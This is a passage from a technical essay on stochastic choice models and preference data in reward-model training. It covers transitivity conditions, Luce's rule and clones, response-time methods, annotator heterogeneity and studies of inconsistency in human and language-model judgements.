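| Gamble better than the safe one in every respect, safe gamble, risky gamble | 95% | 50% | 78% |
| Risky gamble, safe gamble, gamble worse than the safe one in every respect | 50% | 96% | 67% |
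| Three frog calls | 63% | 84% | 69% |

Every row violates strong transitivity and satisfies moderate transitivity. In a 1992 review that He and Natenzon quote, Barbara Mellers and colleagues similarly concluded that people often violate the strong condition, but that there are only a few exceptions to the moderate and weak conditions.

The question about rectangles had a right answer, so the inmates who chose the smaller one were making a mistake, not expressing a different taste. They found the areas harder to compare when the shapes differed, which suggests that misjudgements alone can produce similarity effects. Random preferences alone also don't easily explain the choices between gambles, since students chose the gamble that was worse in every respect 4 or 5 per cent of the time. However, all these frequencies pool many individuals, and pooled choices can violate strong transitivity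 even if no individual's choices do.

Moderate transitivity still rules out many patterns of choice. If A beats B and B beats C, each 95 per cent of the time, the weak condition allows A to beat C only 51 per cent of the time, but the moderate condition requires at least 95 per cent. With three options and no tied probabilities, six possible orders of p(A, B), p(B, C) and p(A, C) satisfy the weak condition, and four of them also satisfy the moderate one. With five options, the share is less than one in seventeen.

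The extra flexibility makes the size of utility differences even harder to recover. Choices reveal the order of the utilities, since A has at least B's utility exactly when it wins at least half the time. They also reveal some facts about distances, for example that the two bicycles are closer to each other than the second bicycle is to the pony. But a 99 per cent split could come from a large difference in utility or a short distance. A developer would need further assumptions to tell these apart, such as that distance depends on measurable features of the text.

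Moderate utility lies between Fechnerian models and weak transitivity, but it neither contains the random-preference account nor falls within it. Random preferences can produce the majority cycle, which moderate utility rules out. He and Natenzon also give an example that moderate utility allows but random preferences rule out, with six options numbered 1 to 6. People always choose 1 and 2 over 3, and 4 over 5 and 6. They also always choose 2 over 5, and 1 over 6. Any ranking that fits these choices and places 3 above 4 must also place 2 above 6 and 1 above 5, and no ranking that fits them can place both 6 above 2 and 5 above 1. A ranking can therefore include at most one of "3 over 4", "6 over 2" and "5 over 1", so the probabilities of these three choices cannot add up to more than 1. Moderate transitivity allows probabilities such as 0.51, 0.47 and 0.47, which add up to 1.45. With enough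 options, choices can therefore refute random preferences even without a majority cycle.

### Chains in preference data and in language models' choices

Singh and Davidov (2026) say in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that researchers rarely check whether choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores, although violations are common. Bradley-Terry and the broader Fechnerian model both rely on this assumption, called *linear stochastic transitivity*, which implies the strong condition.

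Dong and colleagues measured one consequence of such violations in people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. They divided a reward model's excess loss into a part that comes from treating different items as the same and a part that remains because no set of scores fits the pooled choices. As the model's representation became more detailed, the first part shrank and the second grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Majority cycles make the second part positive, but it is also positive when log-odds fail to add up along a transitive chain, as they do under constant trembles.

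Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested strong transitivity directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using choices made by seven open-weight language models rather than by annotators. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

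The researchers sorted each set of items by average win rate and calculated how far each group of three fell short of strong transitivity. Some shortfall is inevitable in a finite sample, so they compared it with simulated data from a model in which the win probability rises with the gap between average win rates. This model only approximates the full class of models with independent errors. They ran the test separately for each combination of wording and order, so that neither could create false violations. On the driverless-car dilemmas, the average shortfall still exceeded the simulated one by 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the language model. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

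Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several consistent rankings. They fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and its own chance of a random answer, so the mixture combines all three accounts. In most cases it predicted pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, and its advantage was largest for the driverless-car dilemmas and the half-lives. When they fitted the mixture to people's answers to the driverless-car dilemmas, the scores in the largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured protecting children and pregnant women, while those in another, with 26 per cent, favoured protecting doctors and executives. These answers came from many people, so the components could reflect disagreement between people rather than individuals changing their minds.

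There is reason for caution about calling the components preferences, because violations also occurred in comparisons of city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two components and forty-first in the dominant one. Of the groups of three that included Denver, 13.8 per cent violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7 per cent overall. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and acknowledge that they cannot separate multiple rankings from errors correlated across comparisons. The results are good evidence against independent errors around a single ranking, but they are not good evidence that language models hold several sets of values.

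### Adding a copy to the menu

Under Luce's rule, people choose each option on a menu with probability proportional to e^r, so adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Choice theorists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960 with an example about records. A person chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony 60 per cent of the time, whichever of two recordings of the symphony is on offer, and has no preference between the recordings. If all three records are on offer, the rule gives them weights of 3, 2 and 2, so the quartet's share falls to 43 per cent. But adding a second recording of the same symphony should hardly reduce how often the person chooses the quartet.

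Transport economists use buses to illustrate the same problem. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and taking a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route. Luce's rule predicts that a third of commuters will use each option. More plausibly, half still drive and the rest split between the buses, so the odds of car against red bus rise from 1 to 2. McFadden's nested logit model handles this by grouping the buses and letting their errors be correlated. For choices between two options, it is also a special case of moderate utility.

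The three accounts predict different results if an experimenter adds a copy of the concise mortgage answer to the menu. Without the copy, annotators choose the thorough answer 70 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that an annotator who trembles picks each answer on the menu with equal probability.

| Account | Thorough | Concise | Copy of concise | Odds of thorough against concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
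| Fechnerian, independent Gumbel errors | 54% | 23% | 23% | 2.3 |
| Constant tremble, w = 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Random preference | 70% | 15% | 15% | 4.7 |
| Fechnerian, same error for both copies | 70% | 15% | 15% | 4.7 |

If the odds change, Luce's rule is wrong for these menus, and so is the assumption of independent Gumbel errors. But we cannot conclude that preferences vary, since the last two rows are identical. Bradley-Terry may still be correct for pairs. In this example, a gap of 0.85 between the thorough answer and either copy fits every pairwise choice exactly.

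Attention can change the odds too. Suppose half the annotators skip the thorough answer on a longer menu because it takes too long to read, and everyone otherwise chooses as before. The thorough answer's share falls to 35 per cent, and its odds against each copy fall to about 1.1, even though nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better.

Context can have stronger effects. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists near-duplicates, similar options and decoys among the additions that change the ratios between people's choices. A decoy is clearly worse than one of the other options but not clearly worse than the rest. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding a decoy can make people more likely to choose the option that beats it. No fixed distribution over rankings can produce this effect, because adding an option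 to a ranking never moves an existing option into first place. For the same reason, errors whose distribution does not depend on the menu cannot produce it, even if they are correlated. If an option's share of choices rises when the menu grows, the menu must have affected how people judged or noticed the options.

Language models can show this pattern as well. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models' answers to survey questions changed when the researcher removed an option they had hardly ever chosen. In the paper's illustration, a model asked about the importance of family gives "very important" a probability of 84 per cent and "not very important" 7 per cent. Without the option "not at all important", the probabilities become 75 and 15 per cent, so the odds of "very important" against "not very important" fall from 12 to 5. Putting the option back raises the share of "very important",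 which even a mixture of fixed rankings could not explain.

### Longer menus and copies in reward training

Developers sometimes ask annotators to choose the best of several responses and then fit scores using Luce's rule. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of people want one kind of response, 40 per cent want another, and people choose at random among responses of the kind they want. If a menu has two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular response gets 30 per cent of the choices and the other gets 40 per cent. Luce's rule then scores the less popular kind ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher. If people compared just one response of each kind, the popular kind would score 0.41 higher.

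The menus usually come from the policy, so this gets worse when the policy already favours the popular kind. If 80 per cent of the policy's responses are of that kind and each menu has four responses, the popular kind makes up 66 per cent of the responses on menus that include both kinds. The popular kind then gets a higher reward than the other kind only if more than 66 per cent of people want it.

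Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on answers to the question of whether Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70 per cent of the time. The reward model picked the annotators' choice in about 70 per cent of test pairs when each menu had one answer of each kind, but in less than 50 per cent when each menu had one concise answer and three informative ones, because the annotators split their votes for informative answers among the three. The same failure would occur with real people who treated the three informative answers as interchangeable.

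Pairwise comparisons avoid vote-splitting, but adding a copy of an option can still change the scores because it changes the average win rates. In the majority cycle described earlier, A, B and C win 55, 50 and 45 per cent of their comparisons on average, so A gets the highest score. If the developer adds a copy of C and compares all pairs equally often, the averages become 50 per cent for A, 57 for B, and 47 for C and its copy. B now scores highest, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If the pairwise choices satisfied Bradley-Terry exactly, adding the copy would not change the existing scores, because they would still fit every pair.

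*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. With two options, the trained policy almost always produced the one that most people preferred. With a third option added, it almost always produced the other one of the original two. Social choice theorists also call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but here the training procedure fails the condition, not the people whose choices it uses.

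*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes weighting each response by how distinctive it is. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Two near-copies split the weight that one of them would have had alone. In the majority cycle, if A, B and C start with equal weights, C and its copy each get half of C's original weight, and A ranks first again.

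Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and compared them, playing three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies to the data moved art to the top. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. The test relies on a measure of similarity between texts, but two texts that differ by one word can give opposite advice. The researchers chose the example to show that the problem can occur, and they say it is still unclear how common near-copies are in real training data.

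## What choices alone cannot settle: response times, annotator identities and rankings

Even with unlimited data, a choice probability does not reveal which option has the higher mean utility unless we assume something about the errors.

Suppose an annotator chooses the thorough mortgage answer over the concise one 60 per cent of the time, although the concise answer is worth 1 unit more to them. When they judge the thorough answer's value minus the concise answer's, their error is +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4, so it averages zero.

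| Probability | True difference, thorough minus concise | Error | Perceived difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1 | +2 | +1 | Thorough |
| 0.4 | −1 | −3 | −4 | Concise |

The true difference could also be −100, with errors of +101 and −151.5. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the general result, which specialists already knew, that if errors can have any distribution with an average of zero, no choice rate reveals a preference, not even 99 per cent. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming symmetric errors, much as the sign estimator assumes symmetric tastes.

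Asymmetry can arise naturally. In an example from the same paper, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The utility of a payment m is m^α, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. The person takes the gamble when α is above 1, which is 40 per cent of the time. But the gamble's utility exceeds that of the sure payment by 0.05 on average, because its advantage is so large when α is high.

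But that average depends on the unit of utility. The formula gives a payment of 1 the same utility in every mood. If we instead rescale the utilities in each mood so that a payment of 20 always has a utility of 1, the choices stay the same but the average difference becomes −0.05. As with the user who enjoys jokes only in some moods, the mean utility is undefined until we choose a common unit.

### Different populations, identical data

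The same problem arises when people differ from one another. In the earlier example about jokes, 70 per cent of users gain 1 unit from a joke, the others lose 3, and with logistic errors the joke wins 52.6 per cent of comparisons. It would win equally often if every user gained 0.10 from it. The joke's average utility is −0.2 in the first population and +0.10 in the second, but anonymous comparisons of the two answers look the same in both. Any method that ranks the answers from these data must rank them wrongly for one of the populations.

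Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking of options by average utility from anonymous pairwise comparisons, whichever continuous formula links utility to choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown this for people who make no errors, and Procaccia and colleagues had shown it for the Bradley-Terry model. Shirali and colleagues add that standard estimation methods cannot recover even the variance of utility differences between people.

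In these proofs, people's utilities can take any values. A developer can learn more from pairwise comparisons if they can assume some structure, for example that a joke a tenth as strong has a tenth of the effect on each person's utility. Users would then choose the answer with the weaker joke 49.5 per cent of the time, which is correctly below half because the joke lowers utility on average. The logistic curve is almost straight for such small differences, so the split depends almost entirely on the average effect. This method works only if everyone has the same noise scale, and it would take about 40,000 comparisons to distinguish 49.5 per cent from an even split.

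Pairwise comparisons without annotator identities still show how often people choose each response over each alternative it was compared with. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls this the conditional preference distribution. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to this distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

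They also show that the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two sources. Some developers create such data by labelling everything from a good model as preferred and everything from a bad model as rejected. Suppose the good model writes the thorough mortgage answer 60 per cent of the time and the concise one 30 per cent, while the bad model writes them 20 and 30 per cent of the time. Among records that contain both, the thorough answer wins 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 75 per cent of the time. The fitted scores are ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 for the thorough answer and ln(0.3/0.3) = 0 for the concise one. These scores predict the same 75 per cent, although nobody compared the answers.

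### Faster answers for larger differences

Response times can partly replace the missing assumption about errors. Psychologists have long known that people answer easier questions faster, even when they only have to say which of two numbers is larger, and experiments with favourite colours and gambles found the same pattern. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that response time depends only on how large a difference the person perceives at that moment, and that people answer faster when that difference is larger.

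In the first example, the annotator perceives a difference of 1 when choosing the thorough answer and 4 when choosing the concise one. The concise choices would therefore be faster, which would be a sign that the errors are lopsided.

Let p be the probability of choosing x over y, F(x)(t) the share of x choices that take no longer than t, and F(y)(t) the same share for y choices. Then x has at least as high a mean utility as y if

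F(y)(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F(x)(t) for every time t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that the condition requires people to have chosen x at least as often as y by every deadline we could set. The next table applies this condition to invented data from two annotators, who each compared the mortgage answers 100 times.

| Choices made within | First annotator: thorough | First annotator: concise | Second annotator: thorough | Second annotator: concise |
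|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 40 seconds | 48 | 30 | 48 | 38 |
| No limit | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Here p/(1 − p) is 1.5. At 20 seconds, the first annotator has made 40 per cent of their concise choices and 50 per cent of their thorough ones, and 40 is less than 1.5 × 50. The condition also holds at the other deadlines. If it holds at every time in between, the thorough answer has the higher mean utility for this annotator. The condition fails for the second annotator at 10 seconds, when they have made 50 per cent of their concise choices and 10 per cent of their thorough ones, because 50 is more than 1.5 × 10. The data therefore do not settle which answer the second annotator prefers.

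The proof is short. An answer within time t means that the perceived difference was at least some size v. The condition therefore requires that differences of at least v favour x at least as often as they favour y, for every v. The mean difference in utility is

u(x) − u(y) = ∫ [P(difference > v) − P(difference < −v)] dv, for v from zero to infinity,

which cannot be negative if the bracket never is. We don't need to know how quickly response times fall as differences grow.

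With no deadline, the condition requires x to have won at least half the choices, so response times cannot directly overturn a majority. But they can do so indirectly: if response times confirm the preferences for A over B and for B over C, then A must have a higher mean utility than C, even if C won most of the choices between A and C.

This test always identifies the better option when errors are symmetric, so a developer who believes they are symmetric loses nothing by using it. This remains true under common error distributions if random delays unrelated to the choice multiply the response times.

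The second result assumes symmetric errors and lets us compare two options that people have never compared directly. Suppose annotators choose the thorough answer over the bare link 80 per cent of the time and the concise answer over the link 60 per cent of the time. For each pair, we take the response time at percentile (1 − p)/p among choices of the winner, where p is the share of annotators' choices that went to the winner. This is the 25th percentile for the thorough answer and the 67th for the concise one. By symmetry, it is the time at which the perceived difference is exactly twice the true one. If the times are 6 and 20 seconds, the shorter time means that the thorough answer beats the link by more, so it is better than the concise answer. We could not validly use average or median times for this comparison.

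The third result assumes that errors have the same distribution in every pair, as in a Fechnerian model, and predicts an exact choice probability. It uses the response time at percentile 1/(2p), where the perceived difference equals the true one. For choices of the concise answer over the link, this is the 83rd percentile. Suppose that percentile is 30 seconds, and 90 per cent of choices of the thorough answer over the link took no longer than that. Annotators should then choose the thorough answer over the concise one 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts 73 per cent from the choice rates alone, so a large disagreement between the two predictions would suggest that the errors are not logistic.

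### Reading takes time too

All three results depend on the premise that larger differences produce faster choices. The formal model in *Time Will Tell* leaves out the time people need to read the options. If reading takes everyone the same time, the first test still works, because both kinds of choice are delayed equally. But someone who prefers short answers may stop reading the long one halfway through. Their choices of the short answer would then be fast because they read less, and the test would wrongly count that speed as evidence of a strong preference.

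Comparing response times across different pairs is even less reliable. Two answers about dividing a pension take longer to read than two about a notice period, so the raw times would make annotators' preference between the pension answers look weaker. Choice rates are already misleading in the same way when hard questions have a larger noise scale, and response times would reinforce the error.

Slips cause trouble as well. An annotator who always clicks on the longer answer without reading either one will respond very quickly, and the test will count these clicks as strong preferences for long answers.

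Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a specific model of how a decision unfolds. A person's impression of which response is better drifts towards the better one at a speed equal to the reward gap r, with random fluctuations along the way. The person decides when the impression reaches a threshold, a, in either direction. This *drift-diffusion model* predicts

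P(A chosen over B) = σ(2ar) and average decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1. The choice rule is Bradley-Terry with a different scale. The table shows the predictions for a = 1, with time in arbitrary units.

| Reward gap | Better response chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
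| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The choices hardly change when the gap grows from 2 to 4, but the decision time halves. Response times are therefore most useful for lopsided pairs, where choices give little information about the size of the gap.

Response times can also separate caution from strength of preference. An annotator with a gap of 0.5 and a threshold of 2 picks the better response 88.1 per cent of the time, as does one with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, but the first takes four times as long. This comparison assumes that both annotators' impressions fluctuate equally.

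If A counts as +1 and B as −1, then for a = 1 the reward gap equals the average choice divided by the average decision time. Using this directly works badly, because any error in the estimated time carries over to the reward. Sawarni and colleagues therefore start with rough estimates r₀ of the gap and t of the average time, and then choose r to minimise the average of

(Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²,

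where Y is the observed choice and T the observed time. They construct this loss so that small errors in r₀ and t have almost no effect on the final estimate. For rewards that are linear in a response's features, they prove that the error of the ordinary choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, whereas the error of their method grows only polynomially.

In tests that included a public dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples, the new loss recovered rewards more accurately than the ordinary one. However, the researchers simulated all the choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model. The tests therefore show that the method works when the model is right, but they don't test whether annotators behave as the model assumes. Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as known, though they note that in language tasks it may depend on the text.

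*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that faster answers reflect stronger preferences within a group of comparisons, such as those by one annotator. Training then pushes the reward model to give the faster comparisons in each group larger reward gaps. A slow reader does not distort the results, because the method never compares one annotator's times with another's. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

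On simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. It also recovered the sizes of utility differences better. The correlation between true and fitted sizes rose from 0.53 to 0.68 when choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, and from 0.50 to 0.56 when choices and times followed a drift-diffusion model.

Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. They grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length, but reward models trained with the response times performed poorly. The researchers suggest that the recorded times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair instead of response time raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by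 3.0 percentage points. But agreement measures preference strength only if people with weak preferences err more often.

Response times therefore look promising in theory but unproven for text. A fair test would record when annotators finish reading and ask them only for a choice.

### Linking answers to annotators

Recording who gave each answer makes it possible to separate lasting differences between people from variation within one person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a simple formula for this. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let D be the variance, across annotators, of each person's average answer to a question. Then

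(disagreement rate between two annotators) − (reversal rate of one annotator) = D/2.

In a large pool that splits 70/30 between the mortgage answers, two randomly selected annotators disagree 42 per cent of the time. To estimate how much of this disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, subtract the rate at which annotators reverse their own choices when asked again. The result is 42 percentage points if everyone has a firm opinion, and zero if everyone has the same 70/30 odds of choosing each answer. A reversal rate of 18 per cent would leave 24 points, a little over half the disagreement.

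The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent apart from that person's fixed tendencies. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem to have firmer opinions than they do. The formula also doesn't explain why annotators reverse their answers. The reversals may still be misjudgements, slips or changes of mood.

The linked answers need not be about the same question. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how often one person would make two given choices, and use it to estimate V, the variance between people in the utility difference of a pair. They then replace the Bradley-Terry probability in direct preference optimisation with

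σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where d is the average utility difference and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In a simulation with three types of user, this moved the policy closer to the one that maximises average utility.

But the correction makes the estimate for the joke worse. The ordinary method estimates its average utility as +0.10 and the corrected one as +0.17, when the true value is −0.2. The formula accounts for how widely people's utilities vary, but not for a minority that loses much more than the majority gains.

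A more demanding design gets the exact average. Suppose a panel of seven users who like the joke and three who dislike it all compare the two answers. For each person, the odds of choosing the joke are e raised to that person's utility gain. Multiplying the odds gives

P(all ten choose the joke) / P(all ten reject it) = exp(7 × 1 − 3 × 3) = e^(−2).

Dividing the exponent by ten gives −0.2, the true average. Shirali and colleagues use this fact to build a training loss that relies only on unanimous panels, but only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous here. They prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss of this kind that recovers the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

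They tested the loss on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. To avoid discarding data, they redrew each set of three answers until all three types agreed. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. Real annotators cannot keep answering until they agree, so it seems more practical to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores. That requires knowing each annotator's type, and averaging still assumes that everyone's errors are equally large.

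### Choosing the best of three

Asking for the best of three responses can reveal differences in taste without any record of who answered. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, first show why pairs are not enough. Like Aouad and colleagues, they describe each person's tastes by a set of weights, β, on a response's features, and they assume Gumbel errors. If half of users have weights β and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, −β, every pair splits evenly, because

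½ σ(z) + ½ σ(−z) = ½ for every z.

This holds for any β, so a population of users with strong but opposite preferences produces the same pairwise data as a population of indifferent users.

Now suppose users choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, whose lengths are coded as −1, 0 and 1. The table compares populations that place different weights on length.

| Weights on length | Any pair | Short, from three | Medium, from three | Long, from three |
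|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 0 | 50/50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50/50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Half +2, half −2 | 50/50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

People with strong tastes in either direction rarely choose the medium answer, so the share who choose it shows how far apart the two groups are. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that if infinitely many users each choose once from at least three options, the data determine the whole distribution of β. This requires that the features vary enough, that the options people see do not depend on their tastes, and that extremely strong tastes are sufficiently rare.

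The theorem also requires each person to follow Luce's rule. If errors on similar answers are correlated, or a third option changes what people pay attention to, the choice shares will change for reasons unrelated to taste, and the method will wrongly treat those changes as differences in β. With only one choice per person, the data also can't show whether β varies between people or with each person's mood. The shares could be the same if half the users always wanted long answers or if every user wanted them half the time.

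Alternatively, a developer could collect many varied pairs from each annotator and estimate that person's β directly. This needs at least as many different pairs as there are features, which is impractical for a large reward model.

The researchers tested triples with simulated users who chose phrases that suited their personality. Thirty per cent of users had one personality, 30 per cent had its exact opposite, and 40 per cent had a third. Each user made one choice. The training method alternates between estimating which group each user probably belongs to and training a separate policy for each group.

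| Accuracy of the best policy for each group | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate policies, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Separate policies, triples | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Triples improved accuracy with the two opposite personalities, but it remained far below the level the same approach reached when it was given the groups and plenty of data. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in any choice among three, whether or not that information helps distinguish the groups.

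### Letting annotators decline to choose

All these designs force a choice even when the annotator has no preference. Saravanan and colleagues therefore add a third answer, which covers ties, refusals and pairs that a person cannot compare. They assume that people who would have given this answer pick either option with equal probability when forced to choose. The next table shows three populations that all produce an even split.

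| Population | Disagreement between two annotators | Reversal rate | "Cannot say" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, which changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

These populations cannot be distinguished from anonymous forced choices alone. Repeating questions identifies the firmly divided population, and a "cannot say" option identifies the one with no preference, but distinguishing all three requires both. For developers, Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out the variation in the first population, personalising the model for the divided one, and asking for more information or abstaining for the one with no preference.

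A lopsided split is ambiguous in the same way. If forced choices favour the thorough answer 70 to 30, up to 60 per cent of annotators may have no preference and be choosing at random. If the figure is 60 per cent, the other 40 per cent all prefer the thorough answer and nobody prefers the concise one. It would then be a mistake to treat the 30 per cent who chose the concise answer as a minority to protect.

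In simulations, the researchers recovered the right action reliably only when they had both kinds of extra data, which are costly to collect. With 16 repeated pairs of answers to a question, the estimate of D has a standard error of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer would probably have to average over many similar questions.

The assumption that annotators with no preference choose as if by coin toss is also doubtful. They may always pick the longer answer, or the one on the left. If they all pick the longer answer, the forced choices will show a preference that nobody has. If each has a different habit, their habits will look like lasting disagreement about the answers when questions are repeated.

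Even an honest "cannot say" is ambiguous. An annotator may think two answers to a mortgage question are equally good, or may not know enough about mortgages to judge them. Equal rewards are right in the first case. In the second case, one answer may be much better, so the developer should ask someone who knows enough to judge. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge" would distinguish these cases.

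## Inconsistency in the data used to train AI systems

Annotators for most preference datasets are never asked the same question twice, so developers know little about how consistent their annotators are. A few recent studies have collected repeated judgements or searched existing data for accidental repeats. They find a lot of inconsistency, but their data cannot show how much of it comes from misjudgements, slips or changes of preference.

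### Seventy-five repeated comparisons

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT in the past. An AI model had written one answer in each pair with access to facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | Choice probability, if all pairs were alike |
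|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71/29 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85/15 |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80/20 |

The last column assumes that every answer is an independent draw with the same choice probability. An 80/20 split, for example, gives an agreement rate of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. In practice the choice probability varies between pairs, so 68 per cent agreement could also come from people who are firm about some pairs and undecided about others.

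The sample is too small to support much more than this. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from about 57 to 77 per cent, which corresponds to choice probabilities between 68/32 and 87/13. The uncertainty is larger than that because the comparisons came from only ten people. The agreement rates for "much better" and "slightly better" differ by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22, so the retest can't rule out a constant tremble rate, under which strength of preference would make no difference to consistency.

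Participants could also answer "about the same", so the 24 changes include moves to that answer as well as true reversals. In the main data, participants chose it 18 per cent of the time. If they chose it equally often in the retest, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes would be moves to a tie. The other ten or so would be reversals. That is about 17 per cent of the comparisons in which the person stated a preference both times, which is close to the rates for gambles.

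The researchers also use the retest to judge their reward model, which predicted 72.8 per cent of the "much better" choices. They describe this as approaching the 73.9 per cent retest agreement. But a model can predict people's choices more accurately than people repeat them, because retest agreement compares two noisy answers with each other. If each person made their usual choice 85 per cent of the time on every comparison, a model that always predicted that choice would be right 85 per cent of the time. The reward model may therefore have room to improve by much more than the 1.1-point gap between the two figures.

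### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no genuine preference to report. They searched for near-repeats in two datasets. In PRISM, people talk to AI models and score the responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons.

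To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model that represents texts with similar meanings as vectors pointing in similar directions. In PRISM, they kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They lowered the threshold to 0.7 for PluriHarms because no one in that dataset saw the same prompt twice. They called a person inconsistent on a pair if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

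Neither figure is a reversal rate. The two prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM cases, but both the prompts and the responses were identical in only 65. So in more than half of the cases, people gave different scores to different answers, and they may have had good reason to. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs are included. Ghafouri and colleagues found an inconsistency rate of 54.9 per cent in a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but a wider pool of 43,933 pairs.

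All 673 cases in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, they expected people to object more to a story about cruelty to a cat if the prompt asked for graphic injuries. In 106 cases, as expected, people scored the prompt judged more harmful more than 15 points higher, and these cases count towards the 240 inconsistencies.

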